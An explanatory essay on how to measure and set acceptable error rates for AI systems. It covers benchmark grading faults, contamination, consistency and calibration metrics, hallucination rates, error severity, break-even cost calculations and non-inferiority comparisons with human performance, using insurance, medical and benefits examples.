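If the answer key is wrong for 3% of questions, a model with a true error rate of 1% will seem to have one of about 4%, and the insurer would reject a system that meets its limit. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that, in tests of 14 models, grading errors in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, made systems look overconfident by penalising them when they were confident and had done the task correctly. When the researchers kept only tasks without known grading errors, nearly every system scored better at predicting its own success. They argue that wrong keys can distort this kind of score more than accuracy.

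Checking every failure by hand will catch right answers that the answer key marked wrong, but testers should also check some of the passes, because a faulty key can accept wrong answers too. Difficulty estimates from a mixed-effects model can help find faulty keys, since a question that almost every strong language model gets wrong may have one.

Another fault is contamination, which happens when test questions get into a model's training data. Suppose a model has seen 200 of 1,000 questions and gets all of those right, but only 80% of the others. It will score 84%, plus or minus 2.3 points, a range that excludes the 80% it would score on new questions. Rewriting the questions can expose contamination if the new versions are no harder than the originals. Harder versions were a problem with *GSM-Symbolic*.

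Keeping the test data secret is a more direct defence. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 NIST announced a testing programme that keeps its data from model developers for this reason. Outside experts can contribute questions and find out how leading models do on them. An insurer's private letters offer similar protection, but if staff keep rewriting the prompt until the model summarises the same 300 letters correctly, the final score will understate the error rate. Only letters that they have not used before can give a fair estimate.

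A test may also measure the wrong ability. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of benchmarks, recommends that testers first define the ability they want to measure and then measure only that. For example, a test that fails a correct summary because it lacks a required heading measures both accuracy and compliance with a format. If the insurer's software can't use a summary without the heading, the failure matters, but testers should count it separately.

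Automatic grading can make the problem worse. The International Network warns that automatic grading pushes testers towards whatever a machine can score easily, and recommends comparing automatic grades with human grades on a representative sample. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) reports that audits of widely used tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, often find incomplete checks, contamination and missing statistical tests. An incomplete check might confirm that an agent issued a refund without confirming the amount.

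Steunebrink also recommends tasks that the best current systems can only just do. Such tasks help tell strong models apart, because they all score close to 100% on easy tasks. But a test made of hard tasks overstates how often a model will fail at routine work.

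## Consistency, confidence and severity of errors

Because an error rate is an average, two systems with the same rate can differ a lot in how useful they are. Suppose two models each get 10% of an insurer's letters wrong. Model A always fails on the handwritten letters, which make up 10% of the total, and gets the rest right. Model B has a 10% chance of failing on any letter, handwritten or not.

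Running each letter several times shows the difference. If a model gets a letter right with probability p, and the runs are independent, then over k runs

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

probability of success every time = p^k

Researchers call these pass@k and pass^k, and average them over all the tasks in a test. For model A, p is 1 on 90 letters and 0 on the other 10. For model B, p is 0.9 on every letter.

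| | One run | At least one of five runs | All five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model B | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |

The middle column matters when something, such as a proof checker, can pick out the right answer. The last column matters when the same request must get the same treatment every time, such as when two customers file identical claims.

Model A is usually easier to manage, because staff can notice the pattern in its errors and handle the handwritten letters themselves. Model B's errors have no pattern, but on a yes-or-no decision, taking the majority answer from five runs would cut its error rate from 10% to 0.9%.

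### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents answered 165 questions from GAIA, which require searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. They also performed tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent helps a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

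Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also gave each agent five rewordings of every task, with typos and abbreviations like those in real messages. In other runs they changed the format of dates and data, or simulated faults such as timeouts. After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the agent's actions for broken rules.

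Their formula for outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) Σ_t (2p_t − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task t. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Over a very large number of runs, model A would score 1 and model B 0.64. With only five runs, B would average about 0.71, because a few runs can agree by luck.

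Outcome consistency was low in all the models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and their costs varied, especially on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. An overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and the quality of stated confidence, rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

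The consistency formula may explain part of this slow progress. An old model that fails a hard task on all five runs scores 1 for consistency, while a newer one that succeeds on three of them scores 0.04, although it is more useful. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that some models were more consistent on harder tasks because they kept failing them. The share of tasks a model completes on all five runs doesn't reward repeated failure, so a buyer should look at it as well.

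The researchers measured robustness by dividing accuracy under changed conditions by ordinary accuracy, capping the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Models differed most in how well they handled reworded requests. Most of the leading models handled them well on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA. The researchers think this is because the airline system in τ-bench allows few valid actions, while slightly misreading a GAIA question can lead to an entirely different search.

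Faults and changed formats did little harm, but the result for faults is weaker than it looks. In the published outline of the code, a fault affects 20% of calls, but the software then retries the call up to three times, with successive chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. On those figures, only about 2% of calls would still fail after the retries.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what agents do, that they used one software set-up for each, and that other researchers might choose different measures. They add that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be in use. The 26 τ-bench tasks are also too few to rank similar models. The study predates GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

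### Calibration and discrimination

A system that makes mistakes is easier to use if its stated confidence helps users spot them. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure discrimination by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and finding the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Chance would give 50%.

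Suppose that three models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 70% | 70% | 0.79 |
| Model D | 95% | 85% | 0.78 |
| Model E | 95% | 10% | 0.995 |

Model C is perfectly calibrated. Its confidence correctly implies that 30 answers are wrong, but not which ones. Model D is overconfident, with an average confidence of 92%, but it discriminates perfectly between right and wrong answers. Someone who checked only the answers given 85% confidence would find every error without checking any correct answers. How well a rule for withholding doubtful answers works therefore depends mainly on discrimination.

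The Brier score combines the two. In the version that Rabanser and colleagues use, it is

1 − (1/T) Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

where c_i is the confidence in answer i, as a number from 0 to 1, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (The usual version leaves out the subtraction from 1, so a lower score is better.) Models C and D have almost the same score despite their opposite faults, so the two parts need separate reporting. The score also rises with accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always claims 95% confidence scores 0.95 without any ability to spot its own mistakes.

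Calibration had improved noticeably in the newer models, especially Anthropic's. Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly underconfident on GAIA, but all the models remained severely overconfident on τ-bench.

Discrimination had not improved on GAIA, and some of the latest models were worse than their predecessors. It had generally improved on τ-bench, but Rabanser and colleagues found that for most models, picking the most confident answers was hardly better than picking at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A model's stated confidence could therefore indicate fairly well how often it fails on questions like GAIA's without reliably showing which answers need checking.

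### How often models guess

A model that lacks a fact can decline to answer or make up a plausible answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, argue that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they score a wrong answer no lower than a refusal. On such a test, a guess with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average. Their test subtracts a point for a wrong answer, so the same guess loses 0.6 points on average.

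The company behind the test, Artificial Analysis, has since removed questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

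The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right, including those it answered partially or not at all. The lowest and highest figures here come from that page and from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the two in between come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model, late 2026 | Reasoning effort | Guessing rate |
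|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

The figure of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are wrong. Consider two invented models that each face 1,000 questions.

| | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 750 | 300 |
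| Wrong | 150 | 70 |
| Declined | 100 | 630 |
| Guessing rate | 60% | 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 15% | 7% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 17% | 19% |

Model G guesses far less often, but its answers are slightly less trustworthy because it can answer far fewer questions correctly. The published scores include a similar case. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), 67. About 12% of its answers must therefore be wrong, which is more than half of the 21% of questions it didn't get right. By contrast, LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has a guessing rate of only 8%.

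The rate is a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, but *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes it as a share of all answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%, which can't be shares of the same total because they add up to more than 100%. The model didn't get 46% of the questions right, and it gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 40% of all questions.

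Figures from different tests can be even further apart. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model at 51% on the older version of its questions, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A hallucination rate depends on the questions asked and the denominator used, so the gap doesn't prove that either figure is wrong.

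Like other benchmark scores, these rates wouldn't carry over to an insurer's letters, where the facts are in the prompt. The insurer could measure guessing by including some letters that omit the claim amount in its tests and counting how often the summary includes one anyway.

### Severity

An error rate gives equal weight to a misspelt name and a refund to the wrong person. It can also miss a fault. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that correctly changes a booking but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. That customer is satisfied, but the same lapse could let a thief who guesses a reference change someone else's booking.

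An evaluation on τ-bench checked whether the agent followed four rules, as well as the outcome. The agent had to make no unauthorised changes, get amounts of money right, verify the customer's identity and resist pressure to bend the airline's policy. The most recent models broke these rules least often. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

Their safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

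with a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits a minor violation in 8% of tasks scores 1 − 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.98. So does one that commits a severe violation in 2% of tasks. Few businesses would regard the two as equally safe if a severe violation means deleting a customer database. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use the same product as a simple measure of risk, but warn that most of an agent's failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason.

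They also report that most violations were of low or moderate severity. This finding depends partly on how they converted the judge's marks. They told GPT-4o, the judge, that a mark of 6 to 8 out of 10 meant "high" severity, and gave exposure of personal data as an example, but then counted marks in that range as medium. An organisation would do better to set its own severity weights, preferably as amounts of money.

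### Errors over several steps

Agents often need many steps to finish a task, and the chance of failure grows with each step. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, a 20-step task succeeds 67% of the time (0.98^20).

Errors in different steps are often not independent, and assuming they are can make the estimated success rate too low or too high. Suppose one step reads the amount of a claim, another reads the policy number, and each fails on 10% of letters. If the failures are independent, both steps succeed on 81% of letters. If both steps fail on the same handwritten letters, both succeed on 90%, so multiplying their success rates gives too low an estimate.

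Assuming that models make errors independently can overstate how much a second model helps as a checker. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If they miss them independently, only 1% of errors get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 10% do. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together, and advise against multiplying success rates without evidence of independence.

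Errors also carry forward. If the first step looks up the wrong customer, the agent can do everything else properly and still refund the wrong person. This formula allows for that, and doesn't assume independence:

P(all steps right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given step 1 right) × …

To use it, the insurer would measure each step only on tasks where the earlier steps had succeeded. The inputs should be the actual outputs of those steps, because tidy examples written for a test may be easier.

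Even then, some failures don't come from any single step. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component seems to have failed. But agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent repaired half of its mistakes in the 20-step task, its success rate would rise from 67% to 82%.

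Testing the whole task avoids most of these difficulties. Pan and colleagues suggest running it repeatedly and measuring how often every run succeeds, leaves the records in the right state and causes no side effects. Their paper is about methods and doesn't measure how often real agents fail at each step, so it can't show how wrong the independence assumption is in practice.

### Whether better models make this unnecessary

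Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability guarantees reliability only at perfect accuracy. A model that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim 100% confidence. They add that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic agent tasks, and that researchers keep making harder tests. Until models reach it, two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways.

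Those differences matter less when the error rate is low. At an average error rate of 10%, success on all five runs can range from 59% (model B) to 90% (model A). At 1%, the range is only 95% to 99%. The objection therefore has some force on consistency for routine work that a model already does almost perfectly. It has less force on severity, since one deleted database in 1,000 tasks may still be too many.

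Consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who uses a model to brainstorm wants different ideas each time, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that such users should leave consistency out of the score.

They also argue that the more an agent does on its own, the more reliable it has to be. A programmer who reads every suggestion from a coding assistant can discard the bad ones, which helps explain why these tools spread despite their mistakes. When nobody reviews the output, every mistake takes effect. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

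The argument assumes that the reviewer catches most of the errors. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten, a 10% error rate falls to 1%, and an unattended system would need an error rate of 1% to do as well. If the reviewer has grown used to approving outputs and catches only half of the errors, 5% of the outputs are still wrong after review.

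## Working out how much error a use can bear

Whether an organisation can accept an error rate of 5% depends on how much it gains from right answers and loses from wrong ones. If it can estimate both in money, a short calculation gives the highest error rate at which the gains still cover the losses.

### The break-even point

Suppose that each right answer saves an organisation an amount G and each wrong one costs it an amount L. If a is the accuracy, the average gain per answer is

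aG − (1 − a)L

This is above zero when

a > L / (G + L)

so the error rate has to stay below G / (G + L).

A mid-2026 version of OpenAI's guide *Model selection* gives the example of a model that looks for fake news. A correct classification saves the $50 that a human review would cost. A wrong one can lead to a review and a complaint, which together cost $300. To save money overall, the model needs an accuracy above 300 / 350 = 85.7% (the guide prints 85.8%), or an error rate below 14.3%.

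At that rate the company breaks even, because in every seven articles the six right answers save $300 in total and the wrong one costs $300. OpenAI recommends aiming for 90% or more, which would earn the company an average of at least $15 an article. The higher target also gives some protection in case the test overstated the model's accuracy.

Only the ratio of L to G matters.

| Cost of an error compared with the saving from a right answer | Break-even error rate |
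|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 6 times | 14.3% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

Errors rarely all cost the same, so L has to be an average. In a customer-service example from OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy*, each case the model solves saves $20. Most failures cost $40 because the customer is passed to a member of staff unnecessarily, but in 5% of failures the customer gives up on the company, which costs $1,000. L is then 0.95 × $40 + 0.05 × $1,000 = $88, and the break-even accuracy is 88 / 108 = 81.5%. Lost customers account for $50 of the $88. If every failure cost $40, the break-even accuracy would be 66.7%.

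OpenAI concluded from pilots of this kind that 85% accuracy could be acceptable if most failures were early transfers to staff. It also concluded that people should keep handling fraud cases, with the model only assisting, because a mistake there would be very expensive.

### Comparing the model with the existing process

OpenAI's news example ignores the mistakes that human reviewers make. A fuller comparison adds up the cost of each process, including its errors. Suppose that a person costs $50 per article and gets 4% of articles wrong, the model costs $1 per article, and any error costs $300. The person's total cost is

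$50 + 0.04 × $300 = $62

The model's is $1 + $300e, where e is its error rate. The two are equal when e = 61 / 300 = 20.3%.

The general formula is

break-even error rate = person's error rate + (person's cost − model's cost) / L

In the example, this is 4% + 49 / 300, or about 20.3%. The model can make as many errors as the person, plus as many more as the $49 saving will pay for. This limit is higher than OpenAI's 14.3% partly because people also make mistakes, and partly because OpenAI counts the $50 saving only when the model is right, as if a person still had to review every article the model got wrong.

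Now suppose that one error in 100 costs $30,000, whoever makes it, perhaps because a publisher sues. The average error costs 0.99 × $300 + 0.01 × $30,000 = $597. The person's total cost rises to $73.88, and the model breaks even at 72.88 / 597 = 12.2%. The limit has fallen because the $49 saving now covers the cost of about 8 extra errors per 100 articles instead of 16. As errors become more expensive, the limit approaches the person's own error rate. If every error cost $30,000, the limit would be 4.2%.

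This assumes that the model's errors are no worse than the person's. If 3 in 100 of the model's errors cost $30,000, compared with 1 in 100 of the person's, the limit would be 6.1%. An organisation therefore needs to know how severe the model's errors and its staff's errors are, and many have never measured their staff's errors.

The price of the model usually matters much less than the cost of its mistakes. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, compared six models on difficult mathematics questions. If waiting for an answer cost nothing, reasoning models were better value than non-reasoning models once a mistake cost more than one cent. If waiting cost $10 a minute, the threshold rose to $10.

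### What the calculation leaves out

Zellinger and Thomson define the price of an error as what the organisation that deploys the system would pay to avoid it. For a wrong medical diagnosis, they divide a malpractice payout of about $500,000 by 1,500, because they estimate that one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit. That gives $333 per error, which they elsewhere round up to about $1,000. This calculation leaves out any harm to patients from errors that don't lead to a lawsuit.

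If a clinic saved $50 per diagnosis and used the $333 figure, it could accept an error rate of 13%. If each error also cost the patient an average of $20,000, the limit would be about 0.25%. Including the patients' losses corrects the arithmetic, but the clinic would still keep the savings while the patients bore the harm. Even a large total saving wouldn't help a misdiagnosed patient unless they received some of it.

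Averages also treat permanent and temporary losses alike. A company can reverse a wrong refund the next day, but an eviction or a missed cancer is harder to undo. In an average, a thousand savings of $50 offset one loss of $50,000, but a small firm may not survive that loss long enough to collect the savings.

Some requirements apply however large the benefit. *Between Theoretical and Empirical Ethics of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence* describes a tradition in ethics that sets non-negotiable conditions for using AI in medicine. It also reports the criticism that one such condition, that AI must always be subordinate to a doctor's judgement, is too abstract to put into practice. The criticism has some force, because such a principle doesn't set a limit on errors. But an organisation can make a person's right to reasons for a refusal a condition of using a system at all, and also set an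 error limit for any system that meets the condition.

Often nobody knows what an error costs. If each right answer saves $50 and an error might cost from $100 to $3,000, the break-even error rate could be anywhere from 33% to 1.6%. Zellinger and Thomson recommend repeating the calculation over a range of costs, and note that the same model is often best across the whole range. An organisation may therefore be able to choose between models without knowing the exact cost of an error, but it can still be unsure whether any of them is good enough.

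The number of people affected at once matters too. In interviews for *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, two Swedish women pointed out that a radiologist might miss a few cancers in a day, whereas a systematic fault in an AI system could be catastrophic. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 cases a month. One system makes about 100 scattered errors a month. Another usually makes none, but about once in 100 months a faulty update makes it get all 10,000 cases wrong. Both average about 100 errors a month, so they have the same break-even point. But an appeals team that can handle 200 cases a month could keep up with the first system's errors and would be overwhelmed when the second system failed.

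### Separate limits by severity

An organisation can deal with some of these problems by setting a limit for each class of error. An insurer that uses a model to summarise letters might choose these:

| Severity | Example | Limit, as a share of all summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A misspelt street name | 5% |
| Moderate | A misstated claim that staff can correct later | 2% |
| Severe | A misstatement that makes the insurer refuse a valid claim | 0.1% |

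The insurer could base the first two limits on costs. The limit for severe errors would be a hard limit, so no saving elsewhere could make up for exceeding it. No test can prove that a system meets a limit of zero. If even one severe error would be too many, the insurer has to stop the model from causing one, for instance by having a person decide every refusal.

The classes need definitions that different graders apply the same way. In *Performance stability despite iteration*, which tested models on Chinese medical licensing exams, two senior clinicians graded each wrong answer. They counted an error as high-risk if it could directly affect a patient's safety or the outcome of treatment. Examples included overlooking an allergy, mishandling an emergency, and errors involving children, pregnant women or elderly patients.

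This kind of grading is still uncommon. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a 2025 review, found that only six studies, a fifth of the total, had analysed the models' failures, and only one had examined the risks to patients. In 2026, *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* graded errors by severity. Of 120 answers from five models, 11 contained a minor factual error, 5 a moderate one and none a severe one. But even if the answers were independent, finding no severe errors in 120 answers would be compatible with a severe error rate of up to about 2.5%.

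### Not worse than people by more than a margin

An organisation can also set a limit on error without putting a price on errors, by requiring that the model is not much worse than people. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes how to use one to compare a new drug with an established one. The tester fixes a margin in advance, measures how well both drugs work, and calculates a 95% confidence interval for how much worse the new drug is. The new drug passes if the upper end of the interval is below the margin.

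Suppose the insurer allows a margin of 2 percentage points. Its staff misstate 4% of 1,000 letters and the model misstates 5% of another 1,000. The model is 1 point worse, with an interval from 0.8 points better to 2.8 points worse. The interval extends past the margin, so the model fails. If the same error rates came from 5,000 letters each, the interval would run from 0.2 to 1.8 points worse, and the model would pass even though the test had shown it was worse than the staff. A "non-inferior" model is therefore not necessarily as good as the staff, and the FDA includes a case like this among its examples.

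*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women that used this method. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program (not a language model) assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers. The researchers counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, and allowed the rate to be up to 20% higher in the AI group. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was just below the limit of 1.20, so the system passed. The confidence interval also included 1, so the trial didn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers.

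A small study could miss a large difference, so finding no significant difference isn't enough to pass a non-inferiority test. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had help from a language model and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The upper end of the interval is the useful part, because it makes an increase of more than 8% in the odds of treatment failure unlikely.

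The margin is a judgement about how much extra harm is tolerable. EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, wants both clinical and statistical reasons for it and says no single rule covers every situation. Practical limits can also influence the margin. *WIse CHoices in the ICU (WICH‐ICU)*, the plan for a trial of fewer routine tests in Swedish intensive care, sets a margin of 3 percentage points for deaths, partly because a margin of 1 or 2 points would need a trial several times larger. The researchers think a true effect near 3 points is implausible, and they will monitor safety every month. An organisation with a small test budget will also be tempted to widen its margin, perhaps without such safeguards.

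The people in the comparison also have to perform normally. If the insurer's staff were rushing and misstated 12% of the letters, a model that misstated 13% would pass too easily. If the insurer compared each new model only with the previous one, the error rate could rise by 2 points with each upgrade and be 10 points higher after five. Comparing every version with the original human error rate avoids this.

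### Whether human performance is the right standard

The main argument for a human standard is that people would otherwise do the work. Suppose that staff make errors in 4% of 10,000 letters a year and a model would make them in 3%. Waiting for a model that reaches 1% would mean 100 extra errors a year. A model slightly less accurate than people may also be worthwhile if it shortens queues or reaches people who now get no help.

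Many people want machines to do better than humans. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) sent a questionnaire to 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. One question described a nurse who refers 84 of 100 patients whose chest pain is an emergency and 66 of 100 whose pain isn't. Physicians wanted an AI system to catch 95 of the emergencies, the public wanted it to catch all 100, and both groups wanted no more than 50 needless referrals. Both groups therefore wanted fewer missed emergencies and fewer needless referrals, although a system can usually reduce one only by increasing the other. Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied, so the figures may not represent either group.

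*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports a small, informal survey of staff at a Danish radiology department. On average, they would accept an error rate of 11.3% from people who read X-rays for arthritis of the knee, but only 6.8% from AI. These averages exclude one of the 45 respondents, who would have accepted 80% from AI. Including that person would raise them to about 11.7% and 8.4%. Earlier research had put the actual error rate at 10% to 14% for human readers and 13% for the department's AI system, so a limit of 6.8% would have ruled out both.

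Other evidence suggests that people care more about accuracy than about whether a person or a machine makes the decision. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients ranked different ways of deciding on treatment. They cared most about the error rate and having a second check, and hardly cared whether a person or an AI did the checking. *Understanding algorithm aversion* found that people turned against an AI forecaster when its error was larger than they would expect from a human, and that the aversion disappeared as the error shrank. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* reports that 61% of participants chose an algorithm when it was cheaper or paid more, compared with 43% when it was equal to a human. It also reports that more participants chose the human as the stakes rose.

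Most of the women in the Swedish mammography interviews felt that mistakes are human and therefore forgivable, while technology in healthcare should simply work. That is a weak reason for being stricter with machines, because a missed cancer does the same damage whether a person or a machine misses it. The worry that one fault could affect many patients is a much better reason, but it supports a limit on systematic errors rather than a lower limit on errors of every kind.

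A human standard also depends on whom the system is compared with and in what setting. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% of Australian dermatologists said that an AI system should match the best dermatologist, a far stricter test than matching an average one. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, models gave better answers than Kenyan clinicians on written cases, especially on safety. The Kenyan trial with real patients found no significant benefit from giving clinicians a model. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the trial tested clinicians using a model rather than a model alone, but they give reason for caution about setting a standard from written cases.

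Utah has had a public argument over these questions. In January 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. In April, the state's medical licensing board sent a letter strongly recommending that the pilot be suspended, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed it. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the system should need access to a patient's existing health record. It made the comparison with the information clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription, so its standard was ordinary human practice rather than the best possible care.

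Deseret News (2026) reports that, according to Doctronic, its system's treatment plans match physicians' plans 99% of the time. This figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, so a plan that repeats a physician's mistake counts as a match. It also doesn't show whether the differences in the remaining 1% are harmless or dangerous.

### Writing the limit down

Once an organisation has chosen a limit, it needs to state the limit precisely enough that two people who ran the test would agree on whether the system had passed. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* recommends criteria that are specific, measurable, achievable and relevant. It gives "safe outputs" as an example of a bad criterion, and its better version is that a content filter flags fewer than 0.1% of outputs in 10,000 trials.

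An organisation shouldn't raise an error limit based on harm because no model can meet it yet. If none can, the organisation shouldn't use a model for that job. Anthropic advises against targets that are unrealistic for current models, which makes sense for development goals but not for limits based on harm.

In another of Anthropic's examples, 90% of errors must cause "inconvenience, not egregious error". Anthropic adds that a real criterion would define both terms. Even with definitions, a limit on the share of errors that are egregious can fail a system that has improved. A system that makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, 5 of them egregious, just passes. An improved version that makes 20 errors in the same number of outputs, 4 of them egregious, fails because only 80% of its errors are inconveniences, although it makes fewer errors of both kinds. Limiting each kind of error as a share of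 all outputs avoids this.

The insurer's requirement for misstated claims could read:

"Staff draw 1,000 letters at random from the past 12 months, excluding any that developers have seen. The system summarises them with the prompt, model and settings it will use in service. Two trained assessors grade each summary against the written definition of a misstated claim, and a third settles disagreements. The system passes if no more than 12 summaries misstate the claim."

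The limit is 2%, but the requirement allows only 12 errors in 1,000 letters because a system with a true error rate of 2% would make 12 or fewer only about 4% of the time. For severe errors, the insurer could add 2,000 letters and require no severe errors in all 3,000, which would be good evidence that the severe error rate is below 0.1%. The insurer should also write down before the test what happens after a failure, so that nobody can reinterpret the result to meet a launch date.

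### Drafting, benefit questions and drug doses

*Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* cites rates of made-up content from about 1–2% in tightly constrained note-taking to over 60% on open-ended medical cases. The acceptable rate varies at least as much from one use to another.

When a model drafts text for someone to edit, most errors only waste time. Suppose a reply takes 20 minutes to write from scratch and 5 minutes to check, and staff time costs $1 a minute. If the employee has to start again whenever a draft is bad, drafting saves time as long as 5 + 20e is less than 20, where e is the share of drafts that are bad. This allows an error rate of up to 75%. But if the employee overlooks one bad draft in ten, and each of those costs $500, the limit falls to 22%. The limit therefore depends mostly on the few errors that the employee misses. The November 2026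 version of OpenAI's *Model selection* likewise notes that a draft for the user's own review may need less polish than one they will share externally.

An error is also harder to define in a draft, because many different replies would be acceptable. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) treats accuracy as how closely an output matches what the user wanted, within a tolerance that depends on the context. A company could count a draft as acceptable if an employee needs less than five minutes to fix it, and set a separate limit for invented facts or promises.

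Suppose instead that a government agency uses a model to tell people whether they qualify for a benefit. Each right answer saves $20 of staff time. In half of its errors, the model tells people they qualify when they don't, which costs the agency $60 for an application it will reject. In the other half, it tells people they don't qualify when they do. Those people may never apply, which costs the agency nothing but costs each of them $3,000. The agency would break even at an error rate of 40% if it counted only its own costs. With the claimants' losses included, the average error costs $1,530 and the break-even rate falls to 1.3%.

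The 1.3% limit assumes that the agency's staff make no mistakes. If they get 5% of the answers wrong, with the same mix of errors, the break-even rate is 5% + 20 / 1,530 = 6.3%. An agency that insisted on 1.3% would reject a model with an error rate of 3%, and claimants would keep getting worse advice from its staff. The agency might sensibly require that the model wrongly discourage no more people than the staff do, both overall and in each main group of claimants. Checking each group matters because a model that misreads the rule for, say, carers could give every carer the wrong answer. People should also keep the right to apply and get a formal decision, whatever the model has told them.

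Checking drug doses needs a measure other than overall accuracy. If 50 of 10,000 prescriptions have a dangerous dose, a program that never raised an alarm would be right 99.5% of the time. A hospital therefore needs one limit for the share of dangerous doses the model misses and another for false alarms.

Suppose that a pharmacist misses 5 of the 50 dangerous doses and the model misses 3, with only one miss in common. The model could replace the pharmacist by the human standard, but using both would leave one dangerous dose undetected instead of three. The hospital should therefore compare the model working alone with the best process available, not just the current one. False alarms limit how well the combination works in practice. If the model flagged 5% of the safe prescriptions, the pharmacist would have to check about 500 false alarms to find 4 more dangerous doses, and might stop reading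 the alarms carefully.

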